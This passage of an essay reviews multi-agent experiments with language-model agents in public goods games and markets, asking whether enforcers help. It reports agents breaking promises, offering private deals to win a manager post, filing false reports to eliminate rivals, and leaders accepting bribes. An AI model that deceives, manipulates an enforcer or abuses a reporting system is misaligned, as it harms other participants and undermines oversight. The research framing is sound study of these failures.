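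In the 50 rounds after these attackers arrived, trades among the original agents were 28.5% lower than when the attackers were programmed cheats. At least some of the original agents were probably guarding against one another, as Hobbes would have predicted. A free mediator could have guaranteed their trades, but protection against cheating doesn't help agents that have stopped making offers.

### Who volunteers to punish

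In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between groups with different rules, a choice Ng and Shen's agents didn't have. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and shared a common pool only with that group. Members of one group could pay a token to add one token to another member's total or remove three from it. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

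In an earlier experiment with people, 93% chose the group with sanctions by the end, and participants contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 behaved similarly, choosing sanctions over 99% of the time and contributing 18.7 tokens. Three of the five reasoning set-ups, all from OpenAI, chose sanctions less than half the time. o1-mini chose them least often, 28% of the time, and contributed 5.4 tokens.

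Cooperative models may have been more willing both to contribute and to join the group with sanctions, so the sanctions did not necessarily produce the cooperation. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its medium setting, always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 tokens. GPT-4o chose that group 97.5% of the time, contributed 13.7 tokens, and almost never punished anyone.

All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Favoring rewards could be a weakness in a population with real defectors, because rewards alone leave a defector ahead, as in the earlier public goods example with bonuses.

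These models date from early 2025, and the contrast between reasoning and ordinary models may no longer hold. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect when there is no mechanism, whether or not they reason. The difficulty with voluntary enforcement also remains, because an agent can decline to join an enforcement scheme for a shared database and still use the database, whereas an agent that avoided sanctions in this game lost access to the other group's pool.

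### Managers who reward and punish

Appointing one agent to punish the others avoids the need for volunteers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* adds a manager to the five-player public goods game described at the beginning. The manager sees what each player contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager has 10 tokens for punishments and 10 for rewards, and each token spent changes the target's earnings by three.

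With a manager, Grok contributed in 100% of cases, up from 16%, and Qwen in 56% to 76%, up from zero. But players could also talk in these games, unlike in the original ones. Talk without a manager raised the rates to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen, so the manager added little.

Groups of five different models were a fairer test because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six combinations of models contributed in at least 99% of cases. Without one, the contribution rate hardly changed for the combination that lacked Qwen, but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points for the five that included it.

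The falls are no larger than one defector could cause alone, since a single player that never contributed would lower a five-player group's rate by 20 points. They therefore don't show that the cooperative models stopped contributing too, as Hobbes's argument implies they would. In groups with both Grok and Qwen, those two had almost stopped contributing by the last round. A lone Qwen among four copies of Claude kept contributing, and that group reached 99.5% without a manager.

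Managers had less effect on lying. Under a manager, Qwen still broke 13% to 33% of its promises about how much it would contribute. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises when everyone could see who was punished and why. When punished players didn't learn who had punished them, those models broke 2% to 4% of their promises. The study ran only five trials of each version, so differences this small could be due to chance.

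When the manager's job paid 5 tokens per round, every model except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep it. Voters rarely removed a manager. Groups of identical models kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Most groups were cooperating well and had little reason to change managers. Qwen's groups were an exception, but they kept their managers too. The agents studied by Hyland-Wood and colleagues were similarly passive towards their cheating host. The right to dismiss a bad enforcer may therefore not be enough to answer Locke's objection.

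### False reports

A manager who sees every contribution doesn't have to rely on agents' promises, but an enforcer in a large market depends on reports, in which agents can also lie. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) with three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. The first two had 16 to 64 agents and the third had 4 to 20.

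Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report permanently removed the accused agent. Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by training a Qwen model on bad medical advice and insecure computer code, both unrelated to the simulations. They told others to win at all costs, and in some versions also hinted at abusing the reporting system or told them to do so.

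The specially trained agents had instructions to follow the rules, and nobody had taught them to misuse reports, but they filed false reports against competitors. Some of their written reasoning described this as a way to eliminate rivals. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

In the fishing simulation, the same agents mostly reported accurately. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so they gained by reporting real offenders. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

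Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements. A small language model could check each report before anyone was removed. The system could also remove agents that filed false reports, but this punished honest mistakes as severely as lies. The other two methods gave each agent a reliability score, which in the simpler version was

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker accepted and *f* the number it rejected. A new agent starts at two thirds. The system adds up the scores of everyone who reports a given agent and runs a check when the total reaches two thirds. Agents with poor scores therefore can't trigger a check alone.

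An agent could exploit the simpler score by mixing true and false reports. After ten of each, its score would still be 0.52. In the stricter version, each false report counts for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent's score falls to 0.07. These penalties reduce only an agent's influence as a reporter, and never fine or remove the agent.

The table gives the results for the specially trained agents. A value of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and a value of 2 means, roughly, that it removed bad agents twice as fast as good ones.

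| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The score with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing false reporters worked best against several groups of agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also produced the worst result in the study. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would do better with escalating penalties.

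Even so, a ratio of 2 or 3 means many good agents lose their place. All four improvements also rely on the checker, and Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge they didn't test attacks on it.

### Leaders who take bribes

Accurate reports achieve little if the offender can bribe the enforcer. Baltaji and Varshney examined this in 4,320 games with five players each. In each of 15 rounds, players divided 10 points between themselves and a common pool, and the leader could fine them. Players could also offer the leader points with a note attached. The leader could accept the points and still fine the player.

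When GPT-5.6 Luna played all the roles, leaders were more lenient towards players that paid. Leaders told to maximise their own earnings fined players that contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if those players had offered no payment, and 1.8 points if they had. For leaders told to put the group's earnings first, the average fines were 2.3 and 0.7 points. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions.

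Claude Haiku 5.5 failed differently. Its players almost never offered bribes, but its self-interested leaders imposed higher fines when payments were possible. Those groups earned 11.5% less because fines destroy points instead of transferring them, and because contributions also fell.

Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one player with a program that never contributed and offered the leader one point per round. This reduced the earnings of Luna's groups by 15% to 19%. Most of the loss came from the missing contributions, but 2 to 9 percentage points came from fines and changes in how the other players behaved.

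Groups with the programmed defector earned less when everyone's contributions, payments to the leader and fines were published. The drop ranged from 3.5% to 15.2% across all six combinations of model and leader's instructions, and only the smallest could easily have been due to chance. In Luna's groups, the other players could see that bribery worked, and they offered the leader at least nine times as much as before. In some of Claude's groups, players contributed less after seeing someone else contribute nothing, even though the leader was fining that player.

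Every game had a leader, so the results don't show whether a corrupt leader is worse than none. As a rough comparison, a group would earn 50 points per round if nobody contributed and nobody paid fines. If everyone contributed everything, it would earn 125 on average across the versions of the game. The worst combination in the experiment averaged 56 and the best 98. Bad leaders wasted much of the possible gain from cooperation, but their groups did no worse than they would have with no cooperation. These leaders had limited budgets for fines and could not seize anyone's points for themselves, so they were much weaker than the monarchs Locke feared.

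### Small groups and selfish majorities

None of these experiments studied a population as honest as the market of 10,000.

| Experiment | Agents in a group | Share of assigned defectors | Instructions to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and mediators | 2 or 3 | None | Maximise own points |
| Barter market | 18 to 34 | 0% to 47% | Maximise own earnings |
| Choice of group | 7 | None | No stated goal |
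| Managers | 5 | None | Maximise own earnings |
| False reports | 4 to 64 | 50% | Compete within the rules |
| Bribery | 5 | 0% or 20% | Maximise own earnings |

A group of five can't contain 1% defectors, because one defector would be 20% of the group. Ng and Shen call their original agents honest, but those agents had instructions to care only about their own earnings, which makes them strategic. Strategic agents need an enforcer more than honest ones do, so most of these experiments probably overstate how much an enforcer would add to a mostly honest population.

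The stakes were also low, which has the opposite effect. In the barter market, an agent whose partner cheated lost goods that had each taken 1 unit to make, and an agent gained about 2 units from each good it traded successfully. That ratio of loss to gain is far below the roughly 98 to 1 at which honest agents in the earlier model start guarding against 1% defectors. No experiment here had a ratio that high, so none tested the conditions under which Hobbes's argument is strongest.

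False reports would also have a different effect in a mostly honest market. Suppose that every report removes the accused agent, and that each of the 100 defectors falsely reports one honest agent per round and lasts three rounds before someone reports it. The defectors would remove about 300 honest agents, or 3%, before they were all gone. If each honest agent makes one mistaken report every 100 rounds, these mistakes would remove about 99 honest agents in the first round and nearly as many in each round after that. Mistakes would soon remove more honest agents than lies had. Most of the agents flagged in the earlier audit example were also honest.

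Bribery could be worse in a larger market. A leader in a group of five can collect bribes from at most four players, but a central authority over 10,000 agents could collect from all 100 defectors. The honest majority would be unlikely to notice, since each honest agent would rarely deal with a defector.

### An experiment closer to Hobbes's argument

A better test would use at least 1,000 agents, ten of them defectors, and pair them at random. The experimenters would select the honest agents by their behaviour, for example those that don't cheat even when they believe nobody will find out. They would also use models from several developers, so that the result didn't depend on one model's tendencies.

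The experiment would vary whether agents can see who the defectors are and whether there is an enforcer. If Hobbes is right, honest agents should often refuse to deal with one another only when the defectors are hidden and there is no enforcer. If they refuse just as often when they can see the defectors, something other than the inability to tell honest agents from defectors is causing the refusals.

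Experimenters should run each combination at low and high stakes. Given the earlier payoffs, honest agents should keep dealing when a betrayal would lose them 8 units and start guarding when it would lose them 198. If they keep dealing even at 198, the third premise is false for those agents, and the case for an enforcer depends on how much the defectors take from them.

The enforcer should be an agent that has to rely on reports and could profit from abusing its position. The experimenters could then compare it with a free mediator and a shared blacklist. They would need to count separately the deals that honest agents refuse to make with one another (Hobbes's problem), the losses to defectors (ordinary theft), and whatever the enforcer takes or wastes (Locke's worry about rulers), because total earnings would not distinguish among them.

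Such an experiment is feasible. If each agent makes one decision per round for 20 rounds, a run takes 20,000 decisions. Five runs of each of the eight basic versions would take 800,000, about 16 times as many as in *CoopEval*. In 20 rounds, about four fifths of the honest agents would never meet a defector. If they guarded anyway, they would be acting out of fear rather than experience, as Hobbes's argument requires.
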